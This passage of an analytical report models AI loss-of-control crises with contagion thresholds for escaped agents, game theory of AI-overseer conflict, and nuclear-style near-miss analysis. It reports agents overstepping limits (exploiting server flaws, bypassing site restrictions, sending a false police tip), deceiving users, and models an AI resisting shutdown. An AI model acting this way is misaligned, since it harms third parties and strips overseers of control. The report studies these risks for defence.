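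The figure of 463 is an illustration, not a forecast, and it is very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's published results on a hacking benchmark, where teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents worked at five levels of effort. The fitted values ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, which would put the threshold between about 1,780 agents and about 90, respectively, if everything else in the illustration stayed the same. Each fit used only three team sizes, and the benchmark tested whether agents could exploit a known software flaw, not whether they could set up more agents.

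The shape of the curve is also uncertain. If coordination takes so much effort that very large groups get less done than smaller ones, the same illustration can show growth only for groups of about 761 to 2,610 agents. If adding agents soon stops helping and the gain from cooperation is small, no group grows. Crawley and Tanaka also assume that agents never run out of computers to take over, which could be true only for a while.

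Their equation describes an average, which can be misleading when the whole group shares one attempt. Suppose, with invented values, that a group loses 10% of its agents each period and a success adds 50%. At the break-even success rate of 20%, it grows by 40% in one period out of five and shrinks by 10% in the other four. The average over many groups stays level only because a few have a run of early successes. A group with exactly one success in five periods ends up about 8% smaller. With these values, a typical group would tend to grow only once it had about 1,900 agents.

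The choice between this model and a branching process affects what defenders should do. In a branching process with m = 1.1, a single escaped agent has a one-in-three chance of starting a lasting lineage. Removing 90% of a large population only delays its growth, by about 24 generations at m = 1.1 and just over two at m = 3. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a lone agent would probably fail, and if defenders pushed a group below the threshold, the rest would probably dwindle. Preventing scattered groups from joining together would therefore be especially valuable.

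A small test can also establish more under some models than others. In a branching process, researchers can estimate m with only a few agents if they observe enough attempts, but they would need to test larger groups to detect a population threshold. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results on security tasks cover teams of no more than 16. They recommend gradually increasing the number of agents in controlled environments and measuring how success changes. This seems sensible even if no threshold exists, since the results would help show whether one does.

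### Measured and assumed parameters

Researchers have measured some of what these models need, but almost entirely in laboratories.

| Parameter | What researchers have measured | What modellers still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of first deviations | Harm in 0–5% of normal tasks, from 20 simulated tasks per model | The natural rate in everyday use |
| Adoption after exposure | Harm in 40–95% of tasks at Tencent | That natural unsafe behaviour is as persuasive as induced behaviour |
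| One whole step, in which one agent passes on a goal and the next acts on it | 58% or 18% in the tests by Das and colleagues | The rate when the first agent's misalignment arises naturally |
| Onward transmission | Weak later steps in the small groups that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied | The rate for harmful behaviour in large systems |
| Number and pattern of contacts | Exposure to memes and other text on Moltbook | Contacts that could carry unsafe behaviour inside companies |
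| Time until recovery | A few cases in which later agents rejected a goal | How soon agents correct themselves or staff isolate them |
| Gain from cooperation | Success rates of teams of up to 16 agents on a hacking benchmark | The gain in larger groups that are trying to add agents |
| Agents added and lost per period | None for a population outside its owner's control | Both values |

A modeller cannot safely combine the measured values into one forecast, because they come from different models, tasks and kinds of behaviour. Wu and colleagues at Tencent propose experiments that would record what each session read and did next, in groups with different patterns of contact. These experiments could measure adoption, onward transmission and recovery in the same system. They would also have to distinguish agents that influenced one another from agents that reached the same bad idea independently,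 since counting independent cases as contagion would inflate the reproduction number.

Even good measurements might not apply during a real incident. Crawley and Tanaka treat the defenders' work as a constant loss rate, and the Tencent model includes it in the rate of recovery. But defenders who noticed an outbreak would speed up their response, and agents that noticed the response might hide or spread faster. The reproduction number would then depend on what each side expected the other to do.

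## How do game models represent conflict between an AI and its overseers?

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. A game model of a loss-of-control crisis usually has two players, an AI system and the people responsible for it. The modeller lists each player's options and gives each player a payoff for every combination of choices. The payoff is a number that shows how much the player values that outcome. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only its own choice.

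A game model can explain how an operator and an AI agent end up in a conflict that neither wants. An operator who expects the agent to resist shutdown may act early and drastically, and an agent that expects drastic action has more reason to resist.

### Schelling's burglar

Prompted by the danger of nuclear surprise attack, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two rational players could frighten each other into a war. In a later version, Schelling (1980) gives the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

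In Schelling's main numerical example, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Peace is therefore best for both. But suppose the opponent might attack anyway, through error or irrationality, with a probability P that both players know. For a player who never makes such errors, the two choices are worth:

waiting = (1 − P) × 1 + P × (−0.5)

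attacking = (1 − P) × 0.5 + P × 0

Attacking is better only when P is above 0.5, and then both players attack. Below that, neither has a reason to attack, and each knows that the other has none, so worrying about the other's worries doesn't change what either does. The model therefore switches abruptly from peace to war, whereas Schelling had expected suspicion to build up gradually.

A spiral does appear if fear makes each player more likely to attack by accident. In Schelling's example, a government that fears attack may set its warning system to react to weaker evidence, which causes more false alarms. Its opponent is then in more danger of an accidental attack and may make its own system more sensitive. An AI company could start a similar spiral by setting an automatic shutdown to trip on weaker evidence, if its agents noticed the change and responded to it.

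### Kahn's ladder

Herman Kahn, whose escalation ladder Payne adapted for simulated nuclear crises, was more interested in how a conflict grows once it has begun. In *On Escalation* (1965), as quoted by the Hudson Institute, he calls escalation a "competition in risk-taking". Either side could usually win a limited conflict by increasing its effort, provided the other did not match the increase. Each side holds back mostly because it fears the other will overreact, and much less because of the drawbacks of the step itself.

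Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* lists 44 rungs in seven groups, from a crisis that is partly pretence to an uncontrolled nuclear war. Kahn used the ladder to generate scenarios and wrote that no path up it was inevitable. A ladder for an AI incident might begin with revoking an agent's passwords and end with shutting down a country's networks, with the agent's possible countermoves beside each rung. It would help planners find options they had overlooked, but not estimate how likely either side was to escalate.

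Kahn also observed that one side can start a quarrel, but reaching an agreement usually takes both. Agreement would be seriously difficult with agents like those in RAND's exercise, which did not communicate at all. Arms Control Wonk (2009) criticises the Cold War literature on escalation for relying on rational choice, which might be rare in a real nuclear crisis. This criticism applies to much of what follows.

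### The confrontation model

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI system that people might switch off. The system receives a reward r in each period it runs. While people remain in control, they shut it down with probability p in each period. The system can "confront" them by permanently removing their ability to stop it. Confrontation subtracts C from the system's payoff once, and Saklakov assumes that it always succeeds.

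The system also has a discount factor γ, which measures how much it cares about the future. If γ is 0.99, it values a reward one period later 1% less. The two choices are then worth:

cooperating = r ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p))

confronting = γr ÷ (1 − γ) − C

Saklakov defines the confrontation incentive, Δ, as the value of confronting minus the value of cooperating. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperating is worth about 50 and confronting is worth 99 − C, so the system gains by confronting if the cost C is below about 49 periods of reward. A less patient system, with γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown, gains only if C is below about 3.7.

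People can also choose between trusting the system and pre-empting it by shutting it down first. Saklakov describes most of the payoffs in words. The numbers in brackets are illustrative, except for the AI's payoffs in the top row, which come from the example above with C = 10.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans trust** | Humans: high (100); AI: high (50) | Humans: very low (−1,000); AI: value of confronting (89) |
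| **Humans pre-empt** | Humans: moderate (40); AI: zero (0) | Humans: low (10); AI: low (5) |

Peace, the top-left cell, is not an equilibrium because the AI can raise its payoff from 50 to 89 by fighting. The humans would not leave peace, since pre-empting a cooperative AI would reduce their payoff from 100 to 40. The only equilibrium is the bottom-right cell, where both sides are far worse off than in peace.

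If the cost of confrontation rises from 10 to 60, the AI's payoff from betraying people who trust it falls from 89 to 39. The AI no longer gains by betraying them, and peace becomes an equilibrium. This happens when the payoff falls below 50 and Δ becomes negative. Saklakov concludes that peace can be stable only if Δ is negative. Strictly, peace is also an equilibrium when Δ is exactly zero, but the AI then has no incentive to keep the peace because it would neither gain nor lose by changing its choice.

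Conflict can still occur when Δ is negative, because the bottom-right cell is still an equilibrium. The AI does better to fight if it expects pre-emption, and the humans do better to pre-empt if they expect a fight. With these numbers, the humans should trust the AI only if they put the chance of a fight below about 6%, so they might attack a system that would have cooperated.

To remove the second equilibrium, people would have to make resistance worse for the AI than accepting shutdown, for example by changing its payoff from 5 to −5. This alone would not be enough, because if the 89 had stayed the same, one side would always want to change its choice, and no pair of choices would be stable.

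In this model, caution could also backfire. Saklakov keeps p, the risk of shutdown per period, fixed but notes that an AI expecting an imminent attack in effect faces a higher p. Suppose nervous operators in the second version of the game double p from 1% to 2%. The AI's value of cooperating then falls from 50 to about 34, below the 39 it would get by confronting, so peace is no longer an equilibrium.

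The assumption that confrontation always works strongly affects the AI's choice. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, the AI in the first version would choose confrontation only if it put its chance of success above about 61%. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes a realistic chance of success a condition for any rational takeover attempt. Many systems that wanted to avoid shutdown would presumably not meet this condition.

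### Could trade make peace stable?

Saklakov proposes building an AI that would never want to confront people, which in the model means a very large C. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) ask what could be done if developers fail to build such an AI. Their game has the following payoffs.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
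| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000; AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0; AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 when it could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Salib and Goldstein argue that current law helps to create it. An AI system is its developer's property, so the developer can delete or retrain it if its goals are not quite right, and the authorities would help the developer if the system resisted. Threatening to punish the system does little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

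The two sides cannot simply promise not to fight, because the winner would leave no court able to enforce the promise. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but it would be fragile. For it to work, people would have to give the AI more than the 1,000 it gets from fighting and still keep more than the 3,000 they get from leaving it alone, so exploiting the AI must yield more than 4,000 in total. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right could work. An AI might also doubt that people would keep honouring a right that cost them money.

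Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then, for example, trade a vaccine design for computing power to use as it liked. Courts can enforce bargains of this size. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001 to each side, which is more than a successful attack. An attack would end the trade, so each side has a selfish reason to keep the peace and can see that the other does too.

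This is an ingenious answer to the problem of credibility, but it depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but discounting limits how much even endless trade can be worth. An endless series of exchanges worth 3 each has a present value of 3 ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. That is only 300 if γ is 0.99, and to exceed 5,000, γ must be above 0.9994. The payoffs are only illustrative, but for any such set of numbers, enough impatience makes attack worth more than any amount of trade.

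Even a patient AI might attack because it fears being attacked. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their solved game still has two equilibria, peace and mutual attack. If peace were worth 5,100 to each side, it would be the better choice only if a player put the other's chance of attacking below about 9%. If it were worth 6,000, the threshold would be 50%. They argue that the law could help by publicly signalling that people intend to cooperate.

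The proposal also requires people to have something an AI would want to buy. An AI that is better than people at every task might still hire them for some tasks, so that it could use scarce computer chips for more valuable ones. But if energy were the scarce resource, the AI would have good reason to take the energy that people need to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if human labour and resources become worthless to AI.

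A more immediate objection is that wealth would make an AI more dangerous. One reader of a forum post about *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether capable systems with property rights would soon own everything. Salib and Goldstein say that rights increase the overall risk only if a moderately powerful system uses them to become so powerful that it no longer fears or needs people. They would deny AI systems the right to copy or improve themselves freely, and would require disclosure to regulators. They also say that conflict with a moderately powerful system is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights would delay it.

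That last argument depends on the prisoner's dilemma being an accurate model. If the real situation were closer to the second version of Saklakov's game, in which peace is already possible, rights would help less and the added wealth would be harder to justify. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. That makes it a sensible test of a remedy, but it does not show that the case is typical.

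### Do real systems behave like players?

Both models assume that an AI has stable goals and plans strategically to achieve them. Saklakov supports this with a theorem by Turner and colleagues showing that in many simple environments, the best policy for most possible reward functions avoids shutdown. But developers do not choose reward functions at random, and a trained system may not follow the best policy for any of them. A model of a patient rival may also be a poor description of agents like those in the summer's incidents, which seem to have evaded restrictions only to complete their tasks.

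The payoffs are also unobserved. Nobody has measured an AI agent's discount factor, and such an agent may not have one. It isn't clear whether a "period" should be a minute or a year, and a 1% risk of shutdown per period means something very different in each case. To allow for errors, Saklakov suggests treating Δ as significant only if confrontation would improve the AI's position by at least 5%, but notes that calculating Δ for a complex system may be impractical.

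Saklakov's game also assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's incentives and knows that the other knows. This assumption fails at step 2 of the five-step chain, where the staff do not know that they have a choice to make between trust and pre-emption. The game fits step 4 better, when people have found the agents and both sides can react.

Neither side is likely to act as a single player. Salib and Goldstein think that copies of an AI with identical goals could be treated as one decision-maker if they can coordinate, but they leave open how to tell one AI from another. This matters for their proposal because a court would need to know which copies a contract bound. They also point out that a company gets most of the benefit of shutting down a misaligned system, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. The company might therefore shut the system down when the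 public would prefer it to wait.

Divisions within a side can also change the dynamics. Schelling shows that a group whose members vote can become gradually more likely to attack as its fear grows, even if every member has a fixed threshold. Such a group can get caught in the spiral that a single rational player would avoid. Saklakov conjectures, but does not prove, that one AI with something to gain from fighting could draw several others into a conflict.

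### What the models show without measured payoffs

Modellers can reply that they don't need exact payoffs to learn which conditions matter. In Saklakov's model, greater losses from confrontation always make peace easier to sustain, and a higher risk of shutdown always makes it harder, whatever the other values are. A company could use this to look for safeguards that make resistance more damaging or less likely to succeed, without making a cooperative system more likely to be shut down. Better evidence about what a system will do should also help, because people in these games sometimes attack only because they are unsure what it will do.

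This reply is convincing for conclusions that hold under several sets of assumptions, but the effect of far-sightedness depends on the model. A far-sighted AI is more dangerous in Saklakov's model, because it has more future reward to protect from shutdown, and safer in Salib and Goldstein's, because it has more future trade to lose. The models differ on whether an AI that avoids conflict can expect to keep running, so advice to make AI systems less far-sighted would be good in the first model and bad in the second.

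Researchers could test some of these predictions in contained experiments. They could tell agents that the chance of shutdown is 1%, 10% or 50%, vary what the agents stand to lose by resisting, and record how often the agents interfere with the off-switch. If the stated risk made no difference, there would be good reason to doubt that the confrontation model describes those agents.

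## What can near misses reveal about the chance of a crisis?

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the risk of a very rare disaster long before AI researchers did. There had been too few meltdowns to estimate the risk from those alone, so engineers counted the times a plant lost some of its protection without serious consequences, and estimated how likely each of these near misses had been to end in core damage. They call this method precursor analysis.

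Applied to AI, the method gives:

crises per year = sum, over all types of near miss, of (near misses per year × escalation probability)

Suppose ten near misses of a single type happen in an average year, independently of one another. If each has a 0.001 probability of escalating into a crisis, the expected number of crises is 0.01 a year, and the chance of at least one in a year is about 1%. If the probability is 0.05, the expected number is 0.5 a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. Near misses average ten a year in both cases, so counting them can't show which escalation probability is right.

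The sum treats each type of near miss separately because a mild type can make up most of the count and add almost nothing to the risk. Suppose nine of the ten near misses are cases of an agent submitting a web form it should have left alone, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of escalating, and the tenth is a rogue deployment with a 1 in 20 chance. The rogue deployment then accounts for more than 99% of the expected crises.

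### How the US nuclear programme works

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. A review of the Reactor Safety Study had recommended the programme in 1978. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main aim is to evaluate the risk from all operating American reactors over a given period, rather than from any one plant.

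NRC staff read inspection reports and the reports that operators file after abnormal events, looking for events that could have led to severe core damage if more equipment had failed. In fiscal 2013, only 52 candidates, or 11.4%, passed the first two screening tests, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*.

According to the NRC, if an event upset the plant, such as the loss of its outside power supply, the staff then calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given that event and any equipment failures that came with it. If safety equipment was only broken or unavailable for a while, they instead calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage during that time.

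For both calculations, the analysts use an event tree of the plant. They mark whatever failed as failed, but anything that worked, such as a pump that started when needed, keeps its usual chance of failing, because it might not have worked.

The NRC calls an event a precursor if the resulting probability is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. It sets a higher threshold for upsets at some plants so that fairly routine shutdowns do not fill the list.

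A case from 2024 shows how the arithmetic works. The NRC lists an emergency diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania that a failed part put out of action for 96 days. The generator provides power for safety equipment if the outside supply fails. Suppose, with invented rates, that the plant would suffer core damage once in 100,000 years with all its equipment available, and three times in 100,000 years without this generator. The increase over 96 days is:

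(0.00003 − 0.00001) × 96 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.000005

That is about 5 in a million, enough to make the event a precursor. The NRC rated the real event "white", the second-lowest of its four colours.

Far more serious cases are rare. An annual NRC report counts 138 precursors in a decade and dates the last significant one to 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving a thin lining to hold in the pressure, and other safety equipment was also in poor condition. NRC analysts estimated that these conditions raised the probability of core damage by about 6 in 1,000. If 138 ordinary precursors each had a probability of 1 in 100,000, their total would be less than a quarter of that increase.

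### What AI analysts lack

The NRC has a separate model of each plant, with failure rates based on decades of experience with pumps, valves and generators. It can calculate how close an event came to disaster because it knows roughly how often each remaining barrier fails. Nobody has comparable figures for the barriers around an AI agent. When an agent tries to slip malicious code into a public project, an analyst would need to know how likely it is that a reviewer approves the code, that people install it before anyone notices, and that the damage persists after attempts to clean it up.

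Nuclear analysts also have a well-defined event to estimate, since core damage is a physical condition that engineers can define and later inspect. The last step of the five-step chain has no such definition, so two analysts could disagree about whether people had lost the ability to restore control.

Operators of American nuclear reactors must report certain events, and the number of reactors and their running hours are known. AI companies, however, mostly choose what to disclose, and few outsiders know how many agents they run or for how long.

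The systems also differ. An AI agent that meets one barrier may try to get round the next, whereas a failed generator does not look for another weak point in the plant. AI developers also replace their models every few months, much faster than a reactor's equipment changes, so a failure rate measured for one model may not hold for its successor.

### Estimating nuclear war from false alarms

Nuclear war between major powers is a closer comparison in one respect, because none has been observed. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, by Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013), models one way such a war could start. One country mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in response. The model combines fault trees with Poisson processes, in which events happen at random around an average rate. Its main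 inputs are the rate of false alarms, the probability of a crisis between the two countries, and the probability that leaders would launch after a false alarm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two serious false alarms a year and leaders would launch after 1 in 1,000 of them. The expected number of wars is then 0.002 a year. If leaders would launch at that rate only during an international crisis, and the countries are in crisis 5% of the time, the expected number falls to 0.0001 a year. So a modeller who counted the alarms perfectly could still be wrong about the expected number of wars by a factor of 20.

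Public records of past alarms and near misses helped the researchers estimate the probabilities of the early steps. But no leader has ever launched nuclear missiles because of a false alarm, so the probability of the last step cannot be estimated from these records. In *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (2018), Baum, Robert de Neufville and Barrett set out 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could begin and collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. They presented this collection as only a first step towards quantifying the model.

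These models show that an analyst can do a precursor calculation for a catastrophe that has never happened, but that the result depends heavily on a judgement about the final step. For AI, the early steps are also harder to count, because an incident may stay secret or unnoticed. Nuclear records long had the same problem. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be false. The public did not learn of this until the 1990s.

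### Did the defences work or nearly fail?

Most near misses can be read as evidence of either safety or danger. Petrov's decision could be evidence that the Soviet system was safe, because it included a person who could reject a bad warning, or that it was dangerous, because it depended on the judgement of whoever was on duty that night.

A near miss gives evidence about both the strength of the last barrier and how often anything reaches it, and it helps to consider these separately. Suppose analysts think a company's last barrier is equally likely to be strong, failing 1% of the time, or weak, failing 50% of the time. On average, they estimate a 25.5% chance of failure. If they also expect something to reach this barrier once in ten years, they expect 0.0255 crises a year.

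Then an agent gets past every other barrier and the last one stops it. A strong barrier was more likely to stop it than a weak one, so the estimated chance that the last barrier fails falls to about 17%. But suppose the analysts also conclude from the event that such challenges will come every two years instead of every ten. The expected number of crises then rises to about 0.087 a year, more than three times the earlier figure. The analysts can trust the last barrier more and still consider a crisis more likely without contradicting themselves.

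People often notice only the reassuring part of a near miss, that disaster was avoided. In an experiment that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley describe in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), participants judged a manager who had skipped safety checks before launching an uncrewed spacecraft. Some read that the mission went well, some that a fault nearly ruined it but luck saved it, and some that the same fault destroyed it. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and much lower after the failure, although the manager had made the same decisions in all three cases.

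In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars. They learned that a severe storm was very likely and that driving through one carried a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. About three-quarters of those told that the rover had come through earlier storms chose to drive on, compared with 13% of those who knew nothing about its past.

Some of that confidence would be rational in real life. A rover with a 40% chance of failure per storm would survive three storms only 22% of the time, so a survivor might well be tougher than its designers thought. Participants in the experiment erred by letting past luck outweigh a risk that the instructions had stated. Nobody can state the risk of an AI near miss, so a run of good outcomes does provide some information, though people can read too much into it.

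The way a near miss is described may also affect how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) later found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that had almost happened. An incident report that records only that no harm resulted encourages the first view. A better report would also record which barriers failed, which one held, and whether anybody had designed it to hold.

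### What the British tests measured

The best-documented AI near miss of 2026, apart from the July attack by OpenAI's agents, is the cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* gives enough detail to separate the results by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
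|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The overall figure of 8% describes none of these models well. The share was about 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The nine runs therefore provide less information than nine separate decisions to break the rules would.

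The test conditions probably increased the number of incidents. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the live internet or to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the task's scope. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes did the same when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

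AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. It is also unsure when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world. An agent that thinks it is in a fictional exercise might do things that it would not do with a customer's accounts.

Like other near misses, the incident is ambiguous. AISI contained it within an hour of the security alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and it was caught by general network monitoring rather than a system designed to watch the evaluation. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public was also suspicious enough to open it only in an isolated environment. AISI concludes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

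### Anthropic's disclosures and METR's catalogue

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier.

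Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that during one evaluation, a model ran into an error on a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's code and used it to finish its calculations. It also reports that another model sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The department's system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached the unit that handles urgent cases.

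Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, as some of the British ones did. How often they occur in ordinary use would therefore depend partly on how often people give agents such tasks, which the report does not measure. Anthropic also tested new safeguards against the reported cases and found that they blocked every one. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence about future cases, because the company already knew what the safeguards had to block.

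An earlier Anthropic disclosure shows how much the number of incidents found can depend on the search. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that scan missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe.

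Dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful incident rate, because many of those transcripts came from settings where the agent had little opportunity to reach an outside system. All four incidents also occurred in evaluations from the same partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet even though their instructions described a simulation without it. In a precursor analysis, the four incidents might count as one repeated failure.

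The broadest collection of incidents is *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the cases first appeared in a report on the risks of agents inside AI companies, which METR published in May 2026 with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

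METR chose 18 of the cases from its own evaluations because they seemed the most interesting of more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its models. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may well reflect how much it publishes, and is not good evidence that its agents misbehave more than other companies' do.

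The catalogue is more useful as evidence of what agents can do. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. METR judges that some cases approached the severity needed to set up a minimal rogue deployment, but thinks a deployment that could survive a determined shutdown attempt was well beyond the agents' observed abilities.

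None of the 44 agents effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. This conclusion is sound for the cases in the catalogue, but an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear there. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or report.

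None of these sources gives the rate of near misses in deployment. Calculating it would require the number of near misses in ordinary use and the amount of use in which they occurred. The AISI evaluation has a clear denominator, but its conditions were unusual. METR's catalogue includes cases from real use but has no denominator.

### Can incident databases supply the frequency?

Public databases, which draw mainly on news reports, collect far more events than any single company discloses. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026) tested how well such a database tracks actual events involving self-driving cars, for which better records exist. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year.

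The researchers took six phases from their model of how a type of incident develops, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated". They then assigned a phase to each of 85 months twice, once using news-based reports in the AI Incident Database and once using the mandatory collision reports. The two agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was:

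(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Going by the database, nothing happened in 54% of the months, although companies reported at least one collision in every month. Allowing for a delay in news coverage barely improved the agreement.

Some of the disagreement is unsurprising, because collision records include minor scrapes that rarely make the news. Counting near misses from news reports has the same problem, since near misses by definition cause no major loss. Abraham and colleagues point out that reports can rise because systems have become more dangerous, because people use them more, or because journalists pay more attention. In their data, the number of self-driving incidents was flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall, though not by a statistically significant amount.

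They argue that experts who know an industry can interpret a database better than a formula can, and illustrate this by identifying the main changes in Californian testing from the incident reports. This is a modest test, because the researchers had already analysed the mandatory records.

The number of recorded AI control incidents may rise for similar reasons. In October 2026, US officials said that AI companies must now notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. This requirement could account for much of any increase in disclosures next year, even if agents behave no worse.

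### Which near misses get reported?

The rules for handling reports also affect which near misses analysts can study. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and applied them to ten cases. They classified each case as "escalate" (countries should coordinate a response), "alert" (countries should share information or offer help) or "discard".

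Under the eighth criterion, a near miss triggers an alert if it reveals a failure that could affect other systems or countries. In one example, researchers took under three minutes to enter an exposed database at Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, which contained 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was low but the potential harm was severe, and the rule correctly distinguished between the two. A few dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control, go straight to "escalate" whether or not harm has followed.

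The framework discarded another near miss, an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Requiring confirmation is reasonable for a system meant to handle AI incidents, but it could be a weakness early in a loss-of-control crisis. In the first phase of RAND's exercise, players did not know whether AI agents, terrorists or China had caused the attack, so the same requirement could have led the framework to discard the case.

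Gomez and colleagues tested their own framework on only ten cases, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently. Their findings about existing law don't depend on those classifications. Under the EU's AI Act and California's law on advanced models, companies mostly have to report only incidents that have caused harm, and as of April 2026 no binding AI rules required them to report near misses. Developers are usually the only people who can see a danger before it causes harm, and they have the least incentive to report it.

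The effect of missing reports depends on which incidents go unreported. With the escalation probabilities used at the start, forty unreported web-form cases would add 0.0004 to the expected number of crises per year, while a single unreported rogue deployment would add 125 times as much. Analysts should therefore worry less about the total number of missing reports than about agents that hide well or companies that keep their worst incidents secret.

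Eurasia Review proposes a short standard record of each case, including the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, how people detected and contained it, and any effects on outsiders. With enough of these records, analysts could estimate how often particular barriers fail, as nuclear engineers do for pumps. For example, if human reviewers had checked malicious code from agents 40 times and approved it twice, a first estimate of their failure rate would be 5%. The records would be much less useful for estimating the failure rates of barriers that no agent had yet reached, such as an emergency shutdown of a whole data centre.

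## How does counterfactual analysis show what an incident might have become?

In counterfactual analysis, the analyst takes a real incident and asks what would have had to be different for it to end much worse. The analyst can begin without the failure rates that precursor analysis needs for barriers AI agents have not yet reached.

Insurers use counterfactual analysis because the worst disasters are too rare for ordinary statistics. *Reimagining history*, a report from the London insurance market (Lloyd's, 2017), uses the term "downward counterfactual" for an account of how a past event could have turned out worse. An upward counterfactual describes how it could have turned out better, and comes to mind much more easily. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, people asked what could have prevented them, but Lloyd's suggests the less natural question of why such an attack had not happened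 before.

### Worse versions of a past event

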